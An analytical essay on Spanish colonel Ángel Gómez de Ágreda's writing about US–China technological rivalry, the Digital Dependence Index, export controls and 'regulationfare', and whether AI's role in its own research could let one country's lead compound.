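# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda on US–China technological competition and the geopolitics of AI

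## His work and his account of digital power

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a colonel in the Spanish Air and Space Force, now in the reserve, who writes about cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and US–Chinese competition for technological leadership. He trained as a military transport pilot and later served as head of cooperation at Spain's Joint Cyber Defence Command, chief geopolitical analyst at the defence ministry, and defence attaché in South Korea and Japan, both American allies that neighbour China and have large electronics industries. He holds a doctorate in engineering from the Technical University of Madrid and is a founding board member of OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory on the social and ethical effects of AI. He wrote the report *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra* (2025) with Gonzalo León and David Ramírez, and signed it in September 2025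 as director of Europavia Middle East.

His books are for general readers. *Mundo Orwell* came out in 2019, and the publisher Ariel reissued it in October 2025. Canepa Brandt (2025), reviewing the book for a Chilean army research centre, says it covers disinformation, cyberwar and lost privacy, and that in the middle chapters Gómez de Ágreda warns that states are building systems of control in the name of security. *Un mundo falaz* (2026), roughly "A Deceitful World", followed in February. It is about the manipulation of perception and the struggle for digital, military and economic dominance. He sets out his views on Washington, Beijing and Brussels in most detail in a journal article from mid-2025, *El papel de la regulación tecnológica en un mundo de convulsiones geopolíticas* (2025) ("The role of technological regulation in a world of geopolitical upheaval").

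### Why "geo" has to include the digital

Geopolitics traditionally deals with things that states fight over but did not make, such as straits, mountain ranges and oil fields. Gómez de Ágreda, building on a 2024 article by Enrique Fojón on "techno-geopolitics", thinks the prefix "geo-" should now include the digital as well, because digital technology has changed the system of international relations itself and not only the areas where people apply it. He lists four changes.

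The most basic point concerns who the actors are and what connects them. A digital connection exists only while somebody, usually a company, keeps the channel open, whereas a sea lane works by the laws of physics and no company can switch it off. Any estimate of the balance of power therefore has to include the companies that run the channels. As evidence that these companies already matter, Gómez de Ágreda points to the embassies that governments have opened to technology companies. This evidence is rather thin, since an envoy shows only that a government wants something from a company. He also counts individual users as actors, because digital tools give them capabilities out of proportion to their size. The earlier book, as Canepa Brandt recounts, describes the hacker collective Anonymous as an example and argues that cyberspace lets small states and non-state groups challenge great powers.

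He then turns to how the system works, and says that countries trade more than ever but that logistics, means of payment, production processes and the goods people want have all changed. He sees the same in finance, diplomacy and intelligence. This is the weakest item on the list, because the telegraph and the shipping container would fit the same description.

Most of his argument rests on the third change he describes, in how states coerce and reward one another. He treats control over digital processes as a kind of ownership of critical resources. Unlike natural resources such as oil, which are distributed around the world by chance, digital resources are made by people and stay concentrated in their creators' hands. A country without its own operating system uses one that somebody else designed and can withdraw.

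The fourth change is in the conduct of politics. Leaders increasingly lead through social media, managing emotions in near real time, and relations within and between countries start to move at the same pace. Public attitudes to security, transparency and the value of information also shift, and governments follow. This change is the closest of the four to the subject of *Un mundo falaz*.

Good data support the claim that digital resources stay concentrated. Mayer and Lu (2022), in *Digital Autonomy?*, counted the digital patents granted worldwide in 2019. American firms held 28 percent, Chinese firms 24, Japanese firms 20, South Korean firms 13 and all European Union firms together 11, leaving about 4 percent for everyone else.

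Still, the contrast with natural resources is too simple in two ways. First, digital equipment needs minerals. Gómez de Ágreda counts raw materials as part of digital dependence and cites China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Second, a country can sometimes recreate a digital resource that another has made, which it can't do with oil. China more or less decided to have its own search engines, and by 2018 foreign ones had about 3 percent of its market. Creators therefore have tighter control over a digital resource than a landowner has over a mine, but that control is less secure. It is hard to say how much less, because few countries have done what China did. Of the 22 countries besides the United States that Mayer and Lu studied, only China and South Korea narrowed the gap with it between 2010 and 2019.

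### Digital dependence and its index

Digital dependence is the degree to which a country relies on foreign hardware, software, infrastructure and patents. Gómez de Ágreda measures it with the Digital Dependence Index from CASSIS, a research centre for foreign and security policy at the University of Bonn. He dates the index to 2020; the published results are from 2022 and use data for 2019. They cover 23 countries, made up of the national members of the G20 plus Estonia, Israel, Kenya and Singapore, but do not include Spain.

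The methodology paper, *Digital Dependence Index* (2022), sets out three parts:

- **Hardware.** Half of this score is the share of imports in a country's total trade in digital goods. The other half is the share of foreign brands among the phones and tablets people use to go online.
- **Software.** Half is the share of imports in trade in digital services. Half is the foreign share of browsers, search engines, operating systems and social media.
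- **Patents.** This is the share of all digital patents granted worldwide in a given year that went to holders from other countries, averaged over seven technical fields.

The three parts have equal weight in the standard version. A score of 0 means a country uses no foreign digital technology, and 1 means it has no domestic supply.

In 2019, for example, Germany imported digital goods worth $103.7 billion and exported $73.2 billion, so imports made up 0.59 of its digital trade. Its dependence on foreign platforms and devices was 0.98. German holders received about 3 percent of the world's digital patents, which gives a patent score of 0.97. Mayer and Lu put Germany's overall score at 0.82, which means hardware and software must average about 0.75. Fairly balanced trade lowers that average, even though nearly everything Germans use to go online is foreign.

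Now to the claim Gómez de Ágreda rests on this index. He introduces semiconductors as his example, then writes that even in the most favourable cases dependence on others for "su diseño, desarrollo y operación" (their design, development and operation) is usually above 80 percent, with the sole exceptions of the United States, China and South Korea. A reader will take that as a figure about chips. It isn't one. The chart he attaches shows the overall index, in which semiconductors are one of the seven patent fields, or one twenty-first of the total score, plus some unstated portion of the trade in electronic components. Where the *Digital Dependence Index* paper does give a number for chips alone, it goes against him. South Korea's dependence on foreign semiconductor patents was 0.82, so one of his three exceptions is itself above 80 percent. (Patents are not factories, of course, and South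 Korea has plenty of those.)

The claim is well supported for digital technology in general. Mayer and Lu score 19 of the 23 countries at 0.80 or higher, from Brazil at 0.92 to five countries at 0.80. The United States scored 0.47, China 0.58 and South Korea 0.66. He leaves out a fourth exception, Israel, at 0.76. He probably lists only three because the paper's top category, "high vulnerability", starts at 0.75 and includes every other country.

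Mayer and Lu had no data on total domestic demand, so their trade figures compare imports with exports, and a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80 percent of the technology a country uses comes from abroad. Kenya and Japan both scored 0.80, though they are far from equal in electronics. High scores are also partly a result of how the patent score is calculated. Shares of the world's patents cannot add up to more than 1, so the average patent score across 23 countries can never fall below about 0.96. A country with balanced trade, half of its platforms and devices home-grown, and Germany's share of patents would still score about 0.66. Low scores can mislead as well, and the *Digital Dependence Index* paper warns that a country may look independent because it buys little.

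The index also omits cloud services, submarine cables and industrial IT systems, because Mayer and Lu found no systematic public data on them, and none of its indicators covers AI models. These are large gaps for an argument about AI, but filling them would probably not make most countries look more independent.

Gómez de Ágreda's article came out before the current edition of the Digital Dependence Index. CASSIS (2023) had already presented an analysis of 37 countries, which again found high dependence on average. In March 2026, the University of Bonn's *Pinpointing Europe’s Digital Dependencies* (2026) announced a full overhaul of the index and reported that American firms based in Ireland make Europe's digital exports look much larger than they otherwise would. Trade statistics record where a product comes from, not who owns the company, while the index is meant to measure foreign control.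 The new version, CASSIS's *Digital Dependence Index 2.0*, covers 51 countries and treats platforms as a separate category.

Its results appeared in October 2026. According to the University of Bonn's *Europe’s Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026), dependence in the European Union rose by half a percentage point between 2010 and 2023, while China's fell by nearly 11 points and that of the United States by 6. The new edition sorts countries into three levels and places most in the middle one, whereas the 2022 results put 20 of 23 in the highest vulnerability category. The scale and the set of countries have both changed, so this difference does not show that the world has become less dependent, but "over 80 percent for nearly everyone" applies only to the old edition and to 2019. The new edition still shows the pattern Gómez de Ágreda drew from the old one, with two powers far less dependent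 than most other countries.

### Companies and states

Gómez de Ágreda went well beyond the index, which compares countries, when he told El Plural (2026) in September 2026 that three big technology firms have "absolute control" over reality and hold more power than states.

This view has some support. On Mayer and Lu's platform and device measure, 19 of 23 countries scored 0.90 or more, which means that almost every search, message and page view in those countries passes through products that foreign companies control. Those companies also collect the data. Courts have had trouble changing this. In 2015 and again in 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the agreement that allowed firms to send Europeans' personal data to the United States, both times after a complaint by Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian citizen. The American firms made some adjustments but, as Gómez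 de Ágreda notes, never stopped operating.

But his own article from the year before contains several counterexamples. The Chinese Communist Party made an example of Jack Ma, the founder of the technology group Alibaba, to show the industry that commercial interests come second to the Party's. In the years after the 2018 break between Washington and Beijing, the United States forced the sale of TikTok's American business to a domestic operator. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers, the large platforms that control access to users, to change processes that Gómez de Ágreda describes as the heart of their business model. A company more powerful than the state in question would not have had to accept such treatment.

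Gómez de Ágreda's article gives a subtler account of the American case than the interview's headline. No American law obliges technology firms to serve the government's aims, he writes, yet the two work closely together. The big firms run sensitive programmes with money from DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US military and the intelligence services. They benefit from lax rules on competition and data, and their executives move in and out of government. This looks like an alliance in which each side needs the other, and it is hard to say who is using whom. Mayer and Lu lean towards the view that the state is using the firms. Their *Global structures of digital dependence and the rise of technopoles* (2025) calls the United States and China "technopoles", powers that have a high degree of technological sovereignty (the ability to make their own choices about critical technologies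 without coercion by suppliers) and use digital infrastructure as an instrument of power.

Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the state. It fails for the United States and China, which have both forced very large companies to act against their wishes. It is much closer to the truth for a middle-sized country that has no platforms of its own and whose main means of pressure is access to its market. Even there, the company's power may belong to its home government, which can order it to cut off a service or threaten tariffs on its behalf.

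Perhaps by power he means control over what people see. El Plural presents the new book as an account of how algorithms take away our "cognitive sovereignty", or people's control over their own picture of the world. On that reading, the three firms outrank states because they decide what billions of people see, while a government can fine a company but cannot see into its ranking system, let alone run it. This claim is more interesting, but "absolute" is still too strong. Firms with that much control in Europe would have very little in China, where American search engines had 3 percent of the market in 2018. Market share is also the wrong evidence for the claim, because the figures behind the index measure which search engine Germans use, not how far it changes what they believe.

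## The contest between the United States and China, and whether it is an arms race

### How the contest began

Gómez de Ágreda traces the contest to China's economic rise, which gave the world an alternative to the Western model. Many countries find that alternative attractive, but Washington reacted defensively because it saw a threat to its digital hegemony. He thinks the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of Chinese investment in infrastructure abroad that began soon after Xi Jinping took power, alarmed the Americans most. He calls it a delayed detonator because it could tie a large part of the world to Beijing's standards by default. The digital side of the programme fits this description because, as Márquez de la Rubia explains in *La batalla por la supremacía tecnológica. EE. UU. vs China*, a chapter for Spain's defence ministry, China links its investment to the recipient country's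 adoption of Chinese technology.

Gómez de Ágreda places the break in the late 2010s, when Xi was consolidating power in his second term and Donald Trump was in his first. He writes that the trigger was the 2018 dispute over the Chinese company Huawei's role in building 5G mobile networks and its links to the Chinese government. In his account, that crisis led the United States to create an "entity list" and impose trade restrictions that have kept growing since.

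The dates need correcting. The Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence, dates from 1997. The Commerce Department added ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in 2016, and Huawei only in May 2019. He may have been thinking of August 2018, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying either company's equipment. The error barely affects his chronology, since others also choose 2018 as the turning point. Marcial Pons' *Estrategias de poder* dates the move to open strategic competition to that year, citing the Trump administration's security and defence strategies and an October speech by Vice President Mike Pence.

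The Commerce Department created the list to keep foreign organisations from getting goods useful for weapons of mass destruction, and two decades later used it against Huawei, which makes phones and antennas. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, objected in May 2019 that "5G is not an atomic bomb," as Muñoz and Mars (2019) reported for El País. Huawei's executives promised that year that their equipment had no back doors and that they would not spy. Washington had some reason to doubt such promises. Brookings' *Huawei meets history* (2021) describes how telecoms companies and their governments made similar ones more than a century ago and broke them in private.

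It is harder to say who started the contest. Gómez de Ágreda says he cannot tell whether Xi's policies were his own initiative or a response to American sanctions. But China launched one of them, Made in China 2025, in 2015, three years before the break. The plan was meant to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology and, according to Márquez de la Rubia, aimed to raise the domestic share of key components and materials to 70 percent within ten years. American pressure may have sped up this shift, but China had already begun it.

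Gómez de Ágreda warns of a split into two parallel technical systems. He compares the rivals to stars that try to draw as many users as possible into orbit around their own standards. Both have adopted, "to a greater or lesser extent", a zero-sum view, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and this frustrates attempts at cooperation. Other countries come under pressure to choose a side. He sees India as an exception because it is important enough to practise multi-alignment, dealing with several powers at once according to its own interests.

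His image of orbits suits China's side of the contest rather well. Dans (2026), in *China no quiere conquistar el mundo*, argues that the United States treats technology as a race for supremacy, while China talks of openness, open-source software and help for poorer countries. In Dans's account, China wants the world to choose to depend on it, which would make much of the contest a competition for customers.

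### Why he expects no lasting supremacy

Gómez de Ágreda doesn't think that either side can win for good. His argument has four main premises, and they are not equally strong.

Gómez de Ágreda begins with the speed of technical change. He argues that whoever develops the next generation of a disruptive technology can reshape the market in their own favour, so each generation gives rivals another chance. He thinks history suggests this will continue, because a leader who stops innovating stagnates and loses its advantages. This is plausible for the United States and China but much less so for everyone else, because only those who can build the next generation of products can take that chance. In Mayer and Lu's figures, only China and South Korea gained on the United States. He adds that technology can also give a medium-sized power a disproportionate advantage, even a dominant position, but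 offers no example.

He then distinguishes inventing a technology from profiting from it. The British invented the tank, and the Germans perfected its use years later. His example from AI is DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems step by step, on tests of mathematics and coding about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Gómez de Ágreda explains that companies must sell their latest product to earn money, which exposes it to rivals who can make more efficient use of it.

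DeepSeek is evidence that a follower can catch up quickly and cheaply, but not that the follower ends up gaining more, which is the point of the tank example. DeepSeek also trained its model on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company.

His next premise is that each actor holds only part of what AI requires and so nearly always depends on others. He takes this from a chart that Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher (2024) adapted from the investment bank Lazard in *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial*. In their account, the United States dominates chip design and the related intellectual property, China is the main supplier of raw materials such as gallium and germanium, and both depend on South Korea, Japan and especially Taiwan for manufacturing. This arrangement holds for now, but both governments are spending heavily to escape it, and China claims Taiwan as its territory.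 In the Ministerio de Defensa's *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos*, a 2024 volume to which Gómez de Ágreda also contributed, the engineer Eduardo Olier expects Taiwan to be a source of intense confrontation for this reason. Mutual dependence can restrain both sides, but it can also give one of them a motive to seize part of the supply chain.

Finally, he argues that the contest has many fronts and that a lead on one need not carry over to the others. Here the evidence is on his side:

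| Front | Who leads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | China, with 61.1% of the world total against 20.9% for the United States | Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher |
| Notable AI models | United States | Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher |
| High-level research, 2018–2022 | China, in 37 of 44 strategic technologies | Márquez de la Rubia, citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute |

The measures in this table capture different things, and a patent count is a poor guide to who has the better AI. Still, the table indicates that neither country is pulling away on every front. People trained in one country also work in the other. Mas (2026) cites an analysis by The Economist which found that half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, had begun their academic training in China.

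Gómez de Ágreda concludes from this that no actor is likely to gain an unreachable lead, even in the short term. He therefore sees very little basis for the "obsessive fear" of a rival's technological supremacy or of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or control it.

The two fears should be treated separately. All four premises are about competition between companies and states, so they give reasons to think a rival will catch up, but none to think a machine cannot improve itself. If the singularity is possible, a close race might even bring it sooner.

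His earlier remarks also make the fear of a rival seem more reasonable than he allows in 2025. In February 2020 he told the Fundación Pablo VI, a Spanish foundation, that the advantage from algorithms, masses of data and automation was comparable to the introduction of iron weapons. He called the race to master AI one of the most important competitions of all time, "whether in the industrial or the military field". The two positions can be reconciled, because iron eventually spread. But an army with bronze swords could lose a war before it got iron. In his chapter of the 2024 defence ministry volume, he writes that the ability to develop better weapons during a conflict could decide its outcome, which would make even a temporary lead a reason for fear.

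### Could a lead compound?

The most serious difficulty for Gómez de Ágreda's argument is that AI systems, unlike tanks, now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The country with the best AI can use it to speed up its research, and the better AI that results speeds up the research again. The leader would then be best placed to build the next generation, so that generation would no longer give rivals an opening.

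Gómez de Ágreda's own work contains the first half of this objection. In *Tecnología y guerra*, a January 2024 article for the Universidad de Navarra, he writes that AI can accelerate innovation, and he makes the same point about machine learning in research and development in the defence ministry chapter. He doesn't ask in either text what happens when AI is used to research AI itself. In the 2024 article, he also doubts whether supremacy in AI is a valid or attainable concept, but notes that every armed force wants it, if only to deny it to the enemy.

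The evidence from late 2026 on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Some of it suggests a speedup. The evaluator METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

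Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

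These results are compatible because AI does more and more of the defined tasks in a research project but is still poor at coming up with the idea, so the work people still have to do can limit the overall pace. OpenAI's own numbers vary in a similar way, from 79 percent success at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. This may already be changing. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Only weeks earlier, the company had reported no significant speed-up.

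Epoch AI measured the gap between the two countries in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Opinions from the industry are less useful. *China va a ganar la carrera de la IA, advierte el jefe de Nvidia* (Ensegundos.do, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race and then that it was "nanoseconds" behind. His company sells chips, and he was urging Washington to move faster. A year later, the three highest-ranked models were all American, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), and the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

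A lag of seven months sounds like good news for Gómez de Ágreda, since nobody would call it unreachable. But a lag can stay the same in months and grow in importance. Suppose that both countries improve at a rate that depends only on how good their AI already is. The follower then passes through every stage seven months after the leader, however fast they both go. If capability doubles every seven months, which was METR's estimate in early 2025, the leader is always ahead by a factor of two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag is worth nearly two doublings, or a factor of almost four. And if AI keeps shortening the doubling time, that factor keeps rising. (This is a rough illustration, because METR and Epoch AI measure different things, and METR's newer figure partly rests on new tasks.)

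In practice the follower can also copy, which shortens the lag. The DeepSeek premise relies on this copying, and its most vulnerable point is the assumption that companies have to sell their best model. A laboratory that gains more from using a model for its own research than from selling it can keep it in house, at least for a while. Anthropic's recent results on cryptography, for instance, came from an internal model, as The Record (December 2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Ideas would still leak out through published papers and people who change jobs, but rivals could no longer study the product itself.

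Gómez de Ágreda's conclusion that supremacy will not last fits the record so far. His stronger claim, that fear of such supremacy has very little basis, was easier to defend when he wrote it in May 2025 than it is now.

### Whether it is an arms race

Gómez de Ágreda does not argue for or against calling the AI contest an arms race. In his 2025 article he calls it a "competición" (competition), a "pugna" (struggle) and a "carrera" (race). In *Tecnología y guerra* he writes that the world is in the middle of a "carrera espacial y armamentística" (space and arms race), but there he is referring to satellites, launchers and the weapons to destroy them.

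An arms race is a build-up in which rivals expand their military capability in response to each other. In his 1958 essay *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington limited the term to progressive, peacetime build-ups between states or coalitions of states. A country that buys weapons for reasons unrelated to a rival's build-up is therefore not in an arms race, and neither are two companies that compete for customers.

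A military build-up involving AI is certainly under way. China has adopted what its strategists call "intelligentised warfare", which Gómez de Ágreda describes as an attempt to win without fighting by influencing the emotions and decisions of enemy leaders. The United States is working with Japan on AI for the drones that will accompany future fighter aircraft. It is less clear how large this build-up is compared with ordinary military spending. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI research took less than 1 percent of the American defence budget in 2020. That figure predates most of the war in Ukraine, in which thousands of drones have been used.

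Washington and Beijing clearly react to each other's moves, but mostly in trade. Márquez de la Rubia describes how American limits on chip exports led China to restrict materials that chipmakers need. The clearest military example in Gómez de Ágreda's work comes from Korea. After five North Korean drones crossed the border near Seoul, he writes, both sides presumably began spending much more on drone swarms and on defences against them. That is a small arms race in the strict sense, though he doesn't call it one.

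Unlike battleships, most AI has civilian uses. Language models, for example, help with office work, and companies would build them even if there were no armies. Gómez de Ágreda notes that in the nineteenth century most advances came from the state, particularly the military, and then passed to civilians, while today innovation more often flows the other way. AI's civilian role makes "arms race" a less fitting label, but it also makes the contest harder to contain. A government that watches its rival's civilian AI improve can't know how much of it will end up in weapons, so it may react as if all of it will.

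The developers are also private companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all American, compete hardest with one another, so an arms race between states does not explain why they release models so quickly. Fear of China does give them a good argument when they ask Washington for support.

By this test the contest as a whole is not an arms race, though it includes one, or the beginnings of one, in military applications. The Foro de Empresas Innovadoras (2025), a Spanish business forum, makes roughly this distinction, saying that geopolitical rivalry leads to both a new arms race and a global technological competition.

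Defenders of the label can reply that the distinction matters little if the technology decides wars. Márquez de la Rubia makes the best case for this view, though he prefers to speak of a "battle for supremacy". He argues that technological advantage has been decisive in war from the bow and arrow to nuclear weapons, and that dominance in chips could settle both economic and military leadership in this century. Edward Geist, a specialist in nuclear history, used the label in the title of a 2016 essay, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race—We must manage it instead*, which shows that people can accept the term and still want restraint. But if everything that adds to a country's strength counts as an arm, so do steel and universities, and nearly every economic rivalry between great powers becomes an arms race.

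The critics object to different things. Scharre thinks the term is inaccurate but still worries that competition will push armed forces to deploy unsafe systems. Avaro (2023), in *La industria de la inteligencia artificial*, treats AI as an industry in which competition and cooperation coexist. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher put "race" in quotation marks and complain that the great powers' rhetoric hides the other participants. Cervantes Noya (2025), in an undergraduate thesis, treats the phrase "AI arms race" as part of a Western discourse that presents China as a security threat. This view has some merit, but, as he acknowledges, China's government also treats AI as a matter of national security.

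Calling the contest an arms race may affect how governments act. Soriano Gatica (2025), in *Geopolítica en la era digital*, analysed speeches by Joe Biden and Xi from 2018 to 2023 and found that both leaders used stories about technology to justify policies as well as to describe the world. A government that believes it is in an arms race has a reason to build weapons and distrust offers of cooperation, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. Gómez de Ágreda makes a similar point about the zero-sum view, though he doesn't apply it to the arms-race label.

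## Export controls, subsidies and rules as weapons

Gómez de Ágreda titles one part of his 2025 article "La regulación como arma geopolítica (¿regulationfare?)", or regulation as a geopolitical weapon. The word "regulationfare" is modeled on "lawfare", the use of legal action to wear down an opponent. He doesn't use the word again or define it further, so its meaning has to be inferred from his examples, which are American limits on chip exports, two large subsidy laws, and presidential orders that appeal to national security. In each, as he sees it, a government writes a technical or economic rule to weaken a rival state or to pull other countries to its side.

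Ordinary regulation protects people from a product, whoever makes it. Sanctions openly punish a target for something it did, and industrial policy builds up a country's own firms. These categories can overlap, as when a subsidy requires the recipient to stay out of China. Gómez de Ágreda offers no test for telling them apart, but asking whether a rule would still make sense if the rival did not exist works fairly well. Crash tests for cars pass because they would still protect people, while a ban on selling AI chips to China would have no purpose.

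### Three models of regulation

Gómez de Ágreda borrows a scheme from a 2020 article by Feijóo and nine colleagues in *Telecommunications Policy*, in which the United States leaves most decisions to the market, Europe regulates to protect individual rights, and the Chinese state directs companies towards collective aims. Feijóo and colleagues expected all three systems to continue on their current paths. They thought it unlikely that the United States would regulate even less, and that the other two could plausibly end up with the European model.

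That last forecast has not held up well. By mid-2025, Gómez de Ágreda observed, China had changed little, Washington seemed to be trying the less regulated path after all, and Europe was loosening its own rules under pressure from industry and the White House. He added that Washington might still change course and try to make companies' decisions subject to its own, which is more or less what happened a year later.

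He also thinks the American and Chinese models are converging in practice. China's policy of civil-military fusion puts civilian research and industry at the service of the armed forces. American firms cooperate with their government voluntarily, but he finds the difference blurred because presidents now invoke national security so often, and not always with full justification. He gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later chaired a national commission on AI and security.

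The two systems still differ in what happens to a company that refuses the government. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. It had never done that to an American firm, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. This punishment supports Gómez de Ágreda's argument. But Anthropic stayed in business and took the government to court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that over a defence contract.

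In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, and in 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Gómez de Ágreda calls the case the Communist Party's first great leap forward in aligning companies with its values, and a display of regulatory muscle while Washington procrastinated. He also counts some recent Chinese rules among the bravest anywhere. China did legislate on data in 2021 and on generative AI in 2023, but stopping a share sale days after a speech was an exercise of discretion, which he objects to when American presidents do it. The case was also not regulationfare, because the target was a domestic company.

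### The case against Washington's measures

The subsidy laws are the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act. Gómez de Ágreda dates both to 2021, when members of Congress introduced the bills, but Joe Biden signed them in August 2022. The CHIPS Act provides $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and companies that take the money may not expand advanced production in China for ten years. The Inflation Reduction Act is mostly about climate and health, but it also gave buyers a tax credit for electric cars assembled in North America. Gómez de Ágreda sees both laws as attempts to force critical industries onto American soil. By the test above, they are mostly industrial policy, and his term fits the ten-year condition best.

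Gómez de Ágreda sees the US export controls as a sign of weakness. He argues that a country confident in its own growth would not need to hold back a competitor, and that such measures would have looked anachronistic in the 1990s, when American dominance was unquestioned. He is wrong about the 1990s, when the United States required licences to sell powerful computers to China and strong encryption to most of the world. In 1996 it also helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate such controls.

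He also says that Washington has been unable to find legal reasons for its measures. The chip controls do have a basis in American law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. His criticism is stronger under international trade law. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation should not judge matters of American national security.

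The security argument has since become harder to take at face value. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States. He called the payment a tariff; the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment does not reduce any danger the chip would pose in the hands of China's army.

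Gómez de Ágreda writes that all this lets Beijing pose as the defender of free trade and international law against arbitrary American actions. He considers the West's departure from its own values at least as dangerous as an unchecked rise of China. The pose is not very convincing from a government that restricts rare earth exports, but he is probably right that countries hurt by American policy find it more convincing.

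He calls executive orders "soft law", by which he means that the next president can cancel them. The term is a poor one because the orders bind federal agencies, but his point about unstable rules has held up well. Agency rules can be just as short-lived. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

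### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

His main evidence that American policy hurts allies comes from China's neighbours. His chapter for the 2024 Ministerio de Defensa volume describes South Korea's few huge conglomerates, which the state strongly supports, and Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment, especially Canon's. He calls their relations with China ambivalent. The chapter doesn't cover American chip policy, which he connects to these countries in the 2025 article. There he writes that none of the three neighbours can afford to move its chip industry abroad, and that Beijing may tolerate regional rivals but would be unlikely to accept neighbours who side completely with Washington.

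To illustrate South Korea's position, he claims that Samsung accounts for more than 20 percent of the country's GDP. This probably compares the group's revenue with GDP, which counts only value added. Revenue includes the value of what Samsung buys from suppliers and much of what it makes abroad, so Samsung's real share must be a good deal smaller.

American policy has still harmed South Korea. The Inflation Reduction Act initially excluded Hyundai's electric cars from its tax credits because the company was building them in Korea. Samsung and SK hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers, run factories in China that need American tools, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they now depend on annual American licences instead of a standing authorisation. The CHIPS Act, by contrast, offered Korean chipmakers billions in grants, and the Korea Herald article that Gómez de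 Ágreda cites is about their fear that Trump would repeal it.

Japan suffers from the policy but also takes part in it. Since July 2023 it has required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and it subsidises factories built in Japan by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, much as Washington does for TSMC factories in the United States.

Gómez de Ágreda wrongly says that defence treaties tie all three to Washington. The treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, and an American law of 1979 provides for arms sales but does not commit the United States to fight. The correction helps his argument. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their factories is the island's best protection, so each advanced plant that TSMC opens in Arizona may reduce Taiwan's security. A treaty ally would not lose security in the same way.

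### Whether the controls have slowed China

Defenders of the controls reject the view that they are a sign of weakness. Algorithms spread through published papers, but only a few companies can make the best chips, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips the next month. If a lead in AI does compound, delaying China by even a few months could matter a lot.

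There is some evidence of a delay. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, about five years after TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its best chips, because their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, is not allowed to sell them to China.

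Restricted chips still reach China despite US export controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, as Castellano (2026) argues of Huawei and Cambricon in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. He writes for investors, however, and his $70 billion figure deserves some caution.

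The average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. The smuggling suggests that Chinese chips are not good enough or not plentiful enough, since buyers would otherwise have little reason to take the risk. I wouldn't conclude much more than that the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, by less than Washington hoped, and have given China's chip industry customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

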